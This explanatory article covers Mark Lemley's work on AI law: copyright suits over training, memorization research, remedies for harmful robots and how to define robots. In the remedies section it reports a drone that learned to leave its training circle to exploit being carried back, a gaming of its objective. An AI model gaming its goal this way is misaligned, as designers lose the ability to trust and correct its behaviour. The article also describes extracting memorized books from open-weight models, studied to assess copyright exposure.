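# Mark Lemley on legal remedies, liability and copyright for AI systems

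## Lemley's career, his AI clients and the law behind the disputes

Mark Lemley is an American legal scholar of intellectual property, which covers patents, copyrights and trademarks. He is the William H. Neukom Professor at Stanford Law School, where he directs the Program in Law, Science and Technology, and he has also practised law for most of his career. Since 2018 he has written, usually with co-authors, about how American law should treat AI systems, including cases where a robot injures someone, a company trains a model on a book, or a chatbot's output does harm. He has also worked on disputes over training as paid counsel to AI companies that authors and artists have sued.

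According to his official Stanford Law School biography, *Mark A. Lemley*, he has written 11 books and 228 articles, and courts have cited his work more than 350 times, including 19 citations by the US Supreme Court. The school calls him the world's most-cited scholar in intellectual property law. He practised for 35 years at five firms, including Durie Tangri, which he co-founded, and later Lex Lumina. He has argued 32 federal appeals. His clients have included Genentech, artists, video game companies, generative AI companies and "nearly every significant Internet company". His courses include remedies and the law of robotics and AI.

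### Liability, remedy and fair use

In a lawsuit, a court first decides liability, which is whether the defendant is legally responsible for the harm. If the defendant is liable, the court then decides the remedy, which is what the plaintiff gets. The remedy is usually money, but sometimes it is an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, which the court enforces with penalties for contempt. A finding of liability doesn't settle the remedy. A publisher might prove that an AI company infringed its copyright, and the judge would still have to choose between making the company pay for the copies, which it can budget for, and ordering it to withdraw the model, which could end the product.

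In the copyright suits most of the fighting so far has been over liability, and it turns on fair use, the American defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. AI companies concede that they copy works in order to train on them, and they defend the copying as fair. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026), sets out the four factors that the Copyright Act tells judges to weigh:

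1. The purpose and character of the use. Transformative use, meaning copying that serves a new purpose or adds a new character, favours the defendant.
2. The nature of the original work. A novel gets more protection than a table of facts.
3. How much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect of the use on the market for the work.

No single factor is decisive, though judges tend to focus most on the first and fourth. Courts have accepted the defence for new technologies before, including home video recorders and internet search engines.

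Two other bodies of law matter when a complaint is about harmful output. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, shields online services from liability for information that someone else supplied. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government, including the courts, from restricting most speech.

### The three suits and the break with Meta

More than one hundred lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright are pending in the United States, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), which Lemley wrote with A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale. Lemley worked for the defence in three of the best known. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which began in January 2023, visual artists are suing the companies behind several image generators. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta for training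 its Llama models on their books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another group of authors sued Anthropic, which makes Claude, on much the same grounds.

On January 13, 2025, Lemley wrote on LinkedIn that he had "fired Meta as a client" because of what he called Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook's "descent into toxic masculinity and Neo-Nazi madness". Meta had just announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, change its rules on hateful conduct and close its diversity programmes. In a later statement reported in ABA Journal's *Stanford Law prof fires Meta as client*, Lemley said that Zuckerberg had taken steps to encourage disinformation and hate speech and to target LGBTQ people both on the platform and inside the company.

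Lemley said his decision to stop representing Meta had nothing to do with the copyright case. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Lawyer Lemley Quits AI Case Citing Zuckerberg ‘Descent’* (2025) reported the day after the post that he still thought Meta was "on the right side" of the dispute, and he hoped it would win. In *‘Neo-Nazi Madness’*, an interview WIRED published ten days after the post, he told Kate Knibbs that his full-time teaching job made it easier for him than for most lawyers to turn the money down. He thought people who could bear the consequences of speaking up had more reason to do so.

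In the same interview, given before any court had ruled on generative AI and fair use, he said he thought the training claims were weak. He thought the plaintiffs' best arguments were about output that is substantially similar to a particular work, and that most of the pending suits were not about such output. The exception was the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, because early versions of its model would generate the lyrics of their songs. He also saw more legal risk in AI search tools that fetch a specific article and answer from its text, since a reader might then not need the original. He expected the companies to push for summary judgment, where a judge decides without a trial, partly because they feared that juries would dislike them. He thought the lawyers or clients behind the many class actions had "stars in their eyes".

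Reactions to the post split, mostly over whether he should have announced the decision at all. Mark McKenna, his partner at Lex Lumina, called it "the right call", and Carrie LeRoy, a Gibson Dunn & Crutcher partner and former student of his, praised his moral courage. Legal Futures' *Lawyer “fires” Meta as client over “descent into Neo-Nazi madness* includes both comments and several hostile ones. Techdirt's *Celebrated Lawyer ‘Fires’ Meta As A Client Over Zuck’s ‘Neo-Nazi Madness’* called the decision "a principled stand".

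Most of the critics were specialists in legal ethics. Eric Cooperstein, who advises other lawyers on ethics, wrote that he could find no rule allowing a lawyer to announce publicly that he was firing a client. Michael McCabe wrote that Lemley was free to withdraw, but that under California's rules even public facts about a client are confidential. He added that insulting a client in the middle of a case was disloyal and could prejudice potential jurors. Michael Frisch, ethics counsel at Georgetown's law school, also saw nothing questionable in the withdrawal, but he saw a potential problem in the public criticism.

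McCabe's fear about jurors did not come true on the main issue, because the judge decided the training question in Meta's favour five months later and no jury heard it. That outcome does not answer the objection about confidentiality and loyalty, which would apply whether or not the client was harmed.

### How the suits came out

In June 2025, two federal judges in the Northern District of California, William Alsup in *Bartz* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey*, held within days of each other that training a language model on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. On the first three fair use factors, both judges found training highly transformative, decided the second factor for the plaintiffs because books are expressive works, and accepted that copying whole books was reasonable for that purpose.

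Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about how to treat pirated copies. Anthropic had bought some books and downloaded others from pirate sites, and it kept all of them in a central library. Alsup analysed the library separately from the training and found that every factor pointed against fair use for the pirated copies. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from similar sites as a step towards training and therefore as part of the same transformative purpose. He considered the source of the books relevant but not decisive.

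The two judges also disagreed about the fourth factor. The authors' theory, now known as market dilution, was that AI output could flood the market for their books even if it copied none of them. According to *Training on Trial*, by the copyright lawyer Barbara Bruni, Alsup rejected this as too speculative. Chhabria thought it might well succeed with better evidence, but the thirteen authors in his case had offered none. They needed to win decisively on market harm because Meta's use was so transformative, according to *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), a summary from PayAuthors, a site that tracks these suits.

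So Meta's victory was narrower than it appears. Other authors could bring the same claim before the same judge and win if they supported it with an economist's testimony and sales figures. Neither ruling covers a model that reproduces the plaintiffs' text. Baker Botts points out that both judges noted there was no evidence of substantially similar output.

Anthropic won on training, but Alsup rejected its defence to liability for the copies in its pirated library, which left it exposed to a trial over damages. In September 2025, before a court could set the remedy, Anthropic agreed to settle with the class of authors for $1.5 billion, in what Bruni ranks among the largest settlements in the history of American copyright litigation. Alsup issued his opinion on preliminary approval that October. Lemley had been right to expect decisions on summary judgment. He looks less prescient about class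 actions, although this class was paid for the piracy and not for the training.

*Kadrey* is not quite over. Meta downloaded the books with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders normally also upload pieces of the file to others, and the authors say Meta thereby distributed pirated copies. Meta now argues that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, as Ernesto Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense*. In June 2026 the authors also asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his fair use ruling, arguing that courts had already disagreed on a new question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

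The first appellate ruling on AI training went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that closed in 2021, trained its legal search engine on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions in its Westlaw database. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. Lemley does not list the suit among his own.

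How much the decision threatens his former clients is debatable. The judges called it an "ordinary copyright case", and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that they made a point of saying it did not concern generative AI. ROSS used Westlaw's material to build a rival to Westlaw, which is much more direct competition than the authors proved against Meta. A Third Circuit ruling also does not bind the California courts. But it is the only appellate decision so far, and copyright lawyers expect plaintiffs in the generative AI suits to test its reach almost immediately. Some critics think the court got the law wrong even for ROSS. The full title of Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) accuses the judges of doing fair use a disservice and misapplying merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there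 are only a few ways to express an idea.

On December 2, 2026, the Third Circuit refused ROSS's request for the full court to rehear the case, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026), a report published on the small technology site Paktechstan. ROSS's lawyers say they will now petition the US Supreme Court, which accepts only a small fraction of the cases it is asked to hear.

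*Andersen*, the oldest of Lemley's three suits, still has no decision on fair use. Judge William Orrick dismissed an early claim that the image model was itself an infringing work, but copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway continue. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), in September 2026 Orrick moved that hearing to September 29, 2027, more than four and a half years after the case began, and set no trial date.

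A ruling may come sooner in the lyrics dispute, which Lemley identified in 2025 as a real problem for an AI company. At a hearing on October 30, 2026, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

### Whether the clients shaped the scholarship

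Lemley has argued in print that training AI on copyrighted works should usually be lawful, and he has taken fees from companies that need it to be. He and Bryan Casey made the argument in "Fair Learning", which they posted in January 2020. *Andersen* began three years later and the other two suits later still, so none of them can have prompted the article. Lemley also repeated the view on the day he dropped Meta as a client.

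The dates do not entirely remove the worry. Lemley had been working for internet companies long before 2020; WIRED's *I Thought I Knew Silicon Valley. I Was Wrong* (2025) names Amazon, Google and Meta among those he has consulted for. Some of these businesses, search engines above all, depend on copying other people's material in bulk. A lawyer who has spent decades on that side of the argument may well have absorbed its assumptions, but it is just as possible that he took the clients because he already agreed with them, and the dates cannot show which.

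Lemley's recent work is open about the connection. A note in his 2026 article with Cooper says that he represented defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, that he was not working for any clients as of July 2026, and that the article uses no company's confidential information. The article's conclusion is unfavorable to his former clients. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work if the work is straightforward to extract from it. Making the model could then itself infringe copyright unless fair use excuses it. They also call that result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

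## A robot that causes harm: who pays, and what can a court order?

*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) begins with a story from a talk at a 2014 Stanford conference, about a drone that engineers were training to stay inside a circle and fly towards its centre. The drone improved for a while, but then it started turning away from the centre and leaving the circle whenever it came near the edge. In earlier tests, the engineers had switched it off each time it left the circle, and someone had carried it back inside to start again. The engineers eventually worked out that its algorithm had learned from this that, from far enough out, the best way to reach the centre was to leave the circle.

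Nobody had made a programming mistake in the usual sense. If the drone had hit a bystander outside the circle, a court that found the engineers liable would still have had to choose a remedy, and Lemley and Casey, who was then a lecturer at Stanford Law School, think that most of the existing remedies fit robots badly. They use "robot" loosely, for any AI system with or without a body, so a program that scores prisoners for parole counts as much as a car does. They expect robots to do six kinds of harm:

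- Unavoidable harm happens even when everything works. A pedestrian steps out too close to a self-driving car for any brakes to stop it in time.
- Deliberate least-cost harm follows from a trade-off that designers make in advance. A car that leaves more room for cyclists on one side has to drive closer to the cars on the other.
- Defect-driven harm comes from a fault or from too little care in the design. A lawsuit over a death at a Michigan car-parts factory alleged that a robot left its own section, entered a technician's work area and crushed her head.
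- Misuse harm starts with people outside the company, or with owners. In 2016 Twitter users bombarded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, with racist and misogynistic messages until it produced the same sort of thing. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.
- Unforeseen harm surprises the designers. In the 1990s researchers trained a system to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it learned that asthma lowered the risk. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The researchers caught the error before it hurt anyone.
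- Systemic harm falls on entire groups. Consumer Reports found that car insurers' algorithms weighed credit scores so heavily that perfect drivers with low scores often paid more than terrible drivers with high ones.

The drone is an example of unforeseen harm, which is the hardest kind for a court to deal with because there may be no defect and no one who behaved badly.

### Who pays

Damages, the money a court awards to make up for a loss, are the easiest remedy to apply to robots, because the plaintiff is still a person or a company. A robot has no money, so someone behind it has to pay. Sometimes one company develops and operates the robot, as Uber arguably did when its self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Even there, Uber had put a backup driver in the car, and neither the driver nor the software braked. In other cases one company writes the software, another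 collects the training data, and a third buys the robot and perhaps modifies it. Each will blame the others. Courts have long settled such disputes between suppliers, but Lemley and Casey warn that when a robot teaches itself, nobody may ever find out who was to blame.

Lemley and Casey also question whether blame should matter. American courts generally make people pay for accidents only if they acted unreasonably. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a defendant is negligent if B < PL, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the size of the loss. The formula suits machines well enough, but a jury cannot cross-examine a robot about its state of mind, and blame does not make software more careful as it does people. Lemley and Casey would therefore move towards no-fault compensation, in which the company pays for the harm its robot causes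 even if no one was careless. The company then has a reason to compare B with PL itself, since it pays for every accident it decides not to prevent. They think many of these claims could eventually move from the courts to a regulatory compensation scheme or social insurance.

Lemley and Casey would not make the company pay for everything. In most crashes between autonomous and human-driven cars at the time, the human had run into the autonomous car, often because it had done something legal but unexpected, such as coming to a complete stop at an intersection. If the company had to pay for those crashes too, careless drivers would escape the cost, and the company would be liable however much it spent on safety. So where a human driver contributed to a crash, Lemley and Casey would still compare the two drivers' behaviour.

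Mark Geistfeld would largely excuse the maker of an autonomous car that is safer overall than human drivers, unless the car had a defect or someone hacked it. Lemley and Casey reply that injured people should not go without any remedy. Ryan Abbott thinks courts should hold computers to a negligence standard, much as they do people. Lemley and Casey also suggest a middle option of judging each robot against others of its type. The law could protect models that are much safer than average, or even shut down the worst 10 percent in a category every year.

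No-fault compensation leaves the harder problem unsolved. A court no longer has to decide whether anyone behaved badly, but it still has to decide which of several companies pays.

### Deterring and punishing a machine

Punitive damages, which a court adds on top of compensation, are meant to punish and deter. Whether they can deter a robot depends on its code. A programmer can write a legal rule as an absolute ban (if the light is red, do not enter the intersection) or as a penalty that the robot weighs against the benefit of going. Most rules will be written as penalties, because absolute bans are too rigid: a car may have to run a red light to avoid an oncoming truck. A robot programmed this way would act like the "bad man" described in 1897 by Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, who cares about the law only because of the penalties for breaking it.

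A robot feels no shame and does not fear prison. An award of damages, however large, will not change what it does unless someone has put the legal penalty into its algorithm. For example, a parole program designed only to minimise reoffending does not take money into account. The penalty therefore has to deter the company, which then has to change the code.

Economists usually recommend setting damages at the harm divided by the probability of getting caught. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot does $100,000 of harm and that victims detect such harm one time in four. If courts award only $100,000, the company expects to pay $25,000 per incident, so it will not spend $30,000 on a precaution that would have prevented the harm. An award of $400,000 raises the expected cost to $100,000, which equals the harm. The extra $300,000 is the punitive part.

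Very heavy penalties for the few people who get caught seem unfair, but Lemley and Casey think this objection mostly disappears with robots. The difficulty is knowing how often harm is detected, which determines how much to multiply the penalty. A crash on a public road rarely goes unnoticed, and self-driving cars record what happened, so their multiplier should be close to one. A parole program could discriminate for years before anyone noticed, which would justify a large multiplier, but no one could say how large.

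A self-driving car that weighs risks needs some figure for the value of a human life, and juries tend to punish companies that write such figures down. If designers add the expected punishment to the car's calculations, the car will overestimate the cost of harm and make worse decisions. Lemley and Casey would keep juries out of some decisions about remedies, or at least limit what they can award.

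Jurors may want to punish a robot for reasons other than deterrence. In *Revenge against Robots*, Mulligan (2018) argues that victims need money and also satisfaction, by which she means regaining the standing that the wrong took from them. She imagines a gardening robot that starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. Other robots of the same model behave normally, and its makers cannot explain what went wrong. She thinks it would be a stretch to blame the makers, and that the robot caused the damage much as a dog causes a bite.

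Mulligan would let the law take some harmful robots away from their owners. She thinks the most satisfying outcome might be an early medieval one, in which the victim gets the robot and could drag it into a field and hit it with a baseball bat. For robots that are unique or very expensive, she suggests milder measures, such as inspecting the code or wiping the memory.

Mulligan's argument depends on whether punishment helps victims, and the psychological evidence she cites is mixed. One study found that taking revenge can keep people thinking about the offender. Another found that revenge satisfies people when the offender understands why he is suffering, which a robot cannot do. Her solution is for an authority or the public to formally recognise the wrong. But if recognition is what helps, a judgment against the company might work just as well, without destroying a useful machine.

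Lemley and Casey accept that the urge is real and that acting on it may make a victim feel better. They still consider it a waste, and compare it to kicking a puppy that can't understand why it's being kicked. They don't expect people to give it up.

### Turning a court order into code

If money deters robots so unreliably, a judge might prefer an injunction. In one way injunctions should work better on robots than on people, because a robot will follow its code every time. But while a human driver knows that she may cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting a child, a programmer has to write that exception into the code, and then decide about adults, dogs, deer and squirrels, and how much risk of a head-on collision each of them justifies. The injunction then requires putting a value on each harm, as damages do.

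A judge can't simply order a company to obey the law, because federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. Lemley and Casey's example of a specific enough order would require a car to stop if the likelihood that a pedestrian is about to enter the intersection is above 0.2 percent. It is hard to see how a judge would choose that number.

This part of the article is dated. Language models now accept instructions in ordinary English, including exceptions, so a company could give one something close to the wording of a court order. But the models don't follow instructions perfectly, and Lemley and Casey saw perfect obedience as the main advantage of giving orders to robots.

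The defendant may also be unable to comply. An owner usually can't change the software. The developer can, but may not be able to remove something the robot has learned on its own. If a court orders the developer of a parole program to make it ignore race, the program may rely instead on the street where a prisoner grew up, which in a segregated city is a close proxy for race.

Even an order that the company can carry out may backfire. Men reoffend more often than women, so a program that predicts reoffending without considering sex overstates the risk that women pose. An order against sex discrimination would then leave women worse off. If a court ordered that a self-driving car never hit a pedestrian, the car might avoid surface streets altogether and add to freeway traffic.

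Lemley and Casey advise courts to order a result, leave the method to the company and allow time for testing. They point out that a company can send software updates to robots it has already sold, so a court order can change those robots too. Such an order is therefore more effective than a ban on future sales. As a result, a customer's robot might also suddenly behave differently because of a lawsuit in which the customer had no say.

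If a robot causes harm because of what it has learned, a court might order the company to withdraw it and train a new one from scratch. Retraining may not fix the problem, though. The drone's engineers controlled its training and still didn't foresee what it would learn. Lemley and Casey think it may be better to go back to a version from before the problem started and modify that.

Lemley and Casey's last resort is the "robot death penalty", which means shutting the robot down. They would allow it if a robot is doing unjustified harm and no less drastic measure will stop it. Courts already order the killing of dogs that repeatedly attack people, and copyright law raises the possibility of destroying AI models that infringe. A shutdown order would have to cover every robot that runs the same code, because destroying only the one that hurt somebody would make no sense except as revenge. Lemley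 and Casey want shutdowns to be rare, because whatever the robot had learned to do well would be lost too.

### California's order to Waymo

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used a partial version of this remedy when it barred the driverless cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company, from the state's freeways. The restriction took effect on November 11 and the DMV announced it six days later, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. This happened on November 5, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said that Waymo's cars kept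 entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

The DMV avoided most of the problems that Lemley and Casey foresaw. It addressed the order to the company, restricting Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports. The DMV only had to name a type of road, without describing a construction zone in terms that software could use or setting a probability at which a car must stop. Waymo can easily keep its cars off freeways, and its engineers remain responsible for teaching the cars to recognise a closure. The restriction also applies to the entire fleet, which makes sense when the cars share their software.

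Side effects are still likely. Some trips that would have used a freeway will now go through city streets, among more pedestrians and cyclists. The order has also had consequences outside California. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had been offering freeway rides in five areas and also stopped them in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

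An agency that issues permits has a much easier task than a judge. The DMV acted six days after the Burlingame incident, without waiting for an injury or a lawsuit, and it can lift the restriction when it is satisfied. Its powers had grown that April, when it approved new rules for autonomous vehicles. Police can now cite the company for a traffic violation by one of its cars, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, and emergency officials can electronically tell a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes. If the cars don't stay out, the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit. Cruise, once a rival of Waymo, faced a more complete shutdown in California when it lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to the California State Assembly.

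Lemley and Casey's warnings apply mainly to judges who try to write instructions for software. Regulators can avoid the problem if the robot needs a permit, but few AI systems other than self-driving cars need one.

### Deciding what counts as a robot

A permit system has to define which machines need a permit. Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that anyone can write a good definition of robots or AI in general. They argue that even experts have failed and that new technology keeps blurring the lines between people, robots and ordinary machines. Legislators who write a definition with one thing in mind end up covering others. A column about the article, Insurance Journal's *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019), gives the example of a 1980s statute on "federal interest computers" that turned out to cover refrigerators. Definitions can also be too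 narrow. Federal vehicle safety standards assume that a driver is human, which could keep machines off the road even if they drive better than people.

Casey and Lemley mainly advise regulating behaviour rather than things, or "verbs, not nouns". If a law must single out robots, they would identify them case by case. They call this Turing's Razor, after the computer scientist Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of how they behave. They offer six functional criteria for these decisions and think courts are generally better than legislators at applying them. If a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and to make it as short-lived as possible.

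They think California's 2018 law on bots defines "bot" so broadly that a person with a smartphone might qualify. As enacted, the law covers an automated online account if "all or substantially all" of its posts or actions do not come from a person. That wording does look too broad, since an account that automatically reposts headlines could count as a bot without using any AI. It also looks too narrow, since a company whose employee approves each AI-written message could argue that its account is not a bot.

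The law's breadth does little damage because it bans only using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Most people who repost headlines are doing neither. The legislature mostly followed the advice to regulate verbs, meaning what people do. The law's narrowness matters more, because a company can avoid it by having an employee click "approve" and still deceive just as many people. A law against the deception itself would cover that too.

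There is still a good case for statutory definitions. A company needs to know before it launches a product whether it must get a permit, register or add a label, and case-by-case court decisions usually come too late. A written definition also makes it more likely that different judges will treat two companies with the same product alike. Short-lived definitions give some of this certainty, but perhaps not enough for a company that spends years developing a car, because the rules could change before the car is ready.

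## A book used to train a model: fair use, copies in the model and ownership of the output

*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is one of nearly 200,000 books in Books3, a collection of pirated e-books that Meta used to train its Llama models. To train on the book, Meta had to copy it. If the model can reproduce the text, the model may be another copy. And if a customer uses the model to write a new story about a school for wizards, a court may have to decide whether anyone owns that story. Lemley has written about all three issues and is most confident in his view of training.

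### Training: copying in order to learn

Lemley and Casey argue in *Fair Learning* (2021) that the law should generally let companies train AI on copyrighted works without permission. Copyright protects the particular way an author expresses something, but leaves facts and ideas free for everyone to use. An engineer who trains a self-driving car on photographs of stop signs wants the car to recognise stop signs, and has no use for the photographer's choices of lighting and composition, which copyright protects. A person can learn the ideas in a book by reading it, which doesn't infringe copyright, but a computer has to copy the whole book to learn from it.

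Courts had accepted similar arguments before. The game publisher Accolade copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's Genesis console. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this was fair use because Accolade had to copy the software to get access to the parts that copyright does not protect. Courts later let Google scan books in bulk to make them searchable.

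Under the rule Lemley and Casey propose, the first fair use factor would presumptively favour a company that copies a work to learn from its unprotected parts, even if the work is a novel and the company copies every page. Market harm would outweigh this presumption only if the use directly interfered with the owner's core market. ROSS competed directly with Westlaw, so it might well have lost under this rule too.

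Lemley and Casey also doubt that companies could license everything they need. Millions of people own the works in a large training set, and most photographs carry no information about who owns them. A company that misses some owners can infringe even if it was careful, and a court can award up to $150,000 per work. Lemley and Casey therefore expect that requiring permission would mostly stop the training and pay nobody. It might also limit training to companies such as Google and Facebook, which already hold huge collections of data.

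This argument is weaker for books than for photographs. Anthropic's settlement with a class of authors suggests that the copyright owners of books can be found in bulk, although finding them took a lawsuit.

The case for fair use is harder to make when a company wants the expression itself. Lemley and Casey's example is a system that learns to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande. They would still protect some systems that learn from her songs, such as one that writes parodies or recognises her songs in order to catch infringers. But they concede that a system that writes pop songs competes with the songs it learned from, which makes fair use a closer question.

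In *Fair Learning* (2021), Lemley and Casey grouped text generators with systems that learn to recognize stop signs, because a text generator needs examples of how people put words together but doesn't need any particular writer's phrasing. That is plausible for drafting emails. It is less clear for fiction, which people also ask modern language models to write, and which the models are good at partly because they learned from novelists. Lemley wrote in 2024 that copyright law "correctly permits" the training of models like ChatGPT and cited *Fair Learning*, but the article supports that claim less firmly than the citation suggests.

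The main objection to Lemley's position is market dilution, the flooding argument that Chhabria took seriously in *Kadrey*. The US Copyright Office endorsed it in a 2025 report, but Lemley and Cooper reply that it "is not the law." They rely on a 2000 Ninth Circuit decision about Connectix, which had copied Sony's software to make a program that could stand in for a PlayStation console. The court called the program a legitimate competitor and accepted that Sony might lose some money because of it.

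The Connectix decision shows that losing sales to a lawful rival is not enough to defeat fair use. But Connectix sold one rival product, while Chhabria was worried about a technology that can produce millions of competing works. No appeals court has decided whether that difference matters. Lemley's own 2021 article also treated competition from AI output as weighing against fair use. That is consistent with his later position if the concession covers only songs similar enough to infringe, but the article does not always limit it that way.

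Lemley and a group of computer scientists, including Peter Henderson, warned in *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) that fair use was not guaranteed, particularly for output that resembles a copyrighted work and harms its market. They tested popular models of the time and found that some output came very close to the original works. They proposed that developers filter both the training data and the output, trace which works influenced a given output, limit how much any single work can affect the model, and use human feedback to discourage copying. They also suggested that the law could shield developers who used strong safeguards. But filtering the output doesn't resolve whether the model itself is a copy, because it leaves the model unchanged.

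### The model: is the book still in there?

A language model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training. Given some text, the model uses them to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token and repeats the process. Nobody can find a chapter of a book by looking through the weights, but training sometimes encodes a passage so strongly that the model may reproduce it. Computer scientists call this memorization. They usually detect it by extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the passage by prompting it.

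Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book in small steps. At each step they took 50 tokens of the text as a prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 exactly. That probability is a product:

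p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The product shrinks fast. If the model gives every correct token a 90 percent chance, it will reproduce the passage only about once in 200 tries. To have a 95 percent chance of reproducing the whole passage, it must give each correct token a chance of about 99.9 percent, and ordinary English is not that predictable.

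Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least one in 1,000, which is far above chance. They ran the same test on a novel published after Llama's training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely passage had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion.

In the Harry Potter book, 91 percent of the text lay in passages that Llama 3.1 70B, a large model Meta released in 2024, had at least a 1 percent chance of reproducing. For 43 percent of the text, the chance was at least 50 percent. The corresponding figures were 0.4 percent and 0.1 percent for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, for whom the suit against Meta is named. Most of the 200 books tested had figures closer to those for *Sandman Slim*.

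The researchers then tried to recover the whole Harry Potter book. They gave the model the first few words of the opening chapter and used software to search repeatedly for the most probable continuation. This produced a copy of all 304 pages that was a 99.2 percent match with the original. Most of the differences were in formatting or American spelling. The same method failed on Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The model produced a different text, but it had retained something about the book, because it named the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned.

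The results create problems for both sides in the lawsuits. AI companies have said that their models contain only statistical correlations, which is hard to maintain when a complete novel can be extracted from one. Authors have described the models as giant copying machines, but this method found little trace of most of their books. The results also make class actions harder, because authors can sue as a class only if their claims raise common questions, and memorization varies even between books by the same author.

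The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper find this definition of little help because, read literally, it covers only copies that the author has authorised, so no copy could infringe. Courts have ignored that problem, and Lemley and Cooper expect them to decide whether an AI model contains copies by looking at what the model can do.

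Lemley and Cooper think that, for Harry Potter, Llama 3.1 70B is close to a compressed music file, which is a copy of a song because a computer can recover the song from it. Microsoft Word, by contrast, is not a copy of Harry Potter, because it will produce the book only if someone types it in. Lemley and Cooper put the probability of extracting each passage at over 95 percent throughout the book. That seems too high for 50-token prompts, given the 43 percent figure above, but Cooper and colleagues did get close to 100 percent with longer prompts.

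A model might reproduce a passage from a book only once in 1,000 tries. The other 999 tries produce different texts, and nobody would say that the model already contained all of those, so it seems odd to say that it contained the one that matches the book. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find that the copy comes into existence only when someone extracts it. They hedge this conclusion because the matching passage may still be far likelier than any single alternative, in which case software that searches for the likeliest continuation can find it on the first try. The probability is therefore only a rough guide to how much effort extraction takes, and their test depends on that effort.

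They conclude that a model contains a copy of a work if and only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Strangely, this means a model could become an infringing copy without anyone changing it, because researchers found an easier way to get the text out.

### If the model is a copy

If a model contains a copy of a book, making or duplicating the model could infringe copyright even if no user ever sees the text. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, since every download makes another copy. Cooper and colleagues use a conservative figure of one million downloads for Llama 3.1 70B, which could mean one million infringing copies of Harry Potter. A company like OpenAI, which keeps its weights private, makes far fewer copies. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, but they think a strict reading of the law leads to that result.

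Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, which for an AI model would be a version of the "robot death penalty". The New York Times has asked for this in its suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. Lemley and Cooper think judges have good reasons not to destroy models. They also say that the milder remedy, removing only the infringing book, is very difficult and perhaps impossible to carry out completely, and that trying can damage the model in other ways.

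A developer could argue that the copying is *de minimis*, meaning too trivial to count. Courts have sometimes accepted this when a work appears for a moment in the background of a film. Lemley and Cooper would extend it to a memorized book that users can't extract in practice. No court has done that, and Lemley and Cooper cite a study that found the defence usually fails. It would also do little for open-weight models, because a company can block a passage before a chatbot's user sees it but can't do so when people run the model on their own computers.

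Fair use looks like a more promising defense. If a model has memorized a book but produces only new text, most of the arguments that training on the book is fair use also apply to the copy in the model. However, a training set normally stays inside the company, while the model is often the product. That difference matters more now that the Supreme Court has given commercial purpose more weight in its 2023 Andy Warhol decision.

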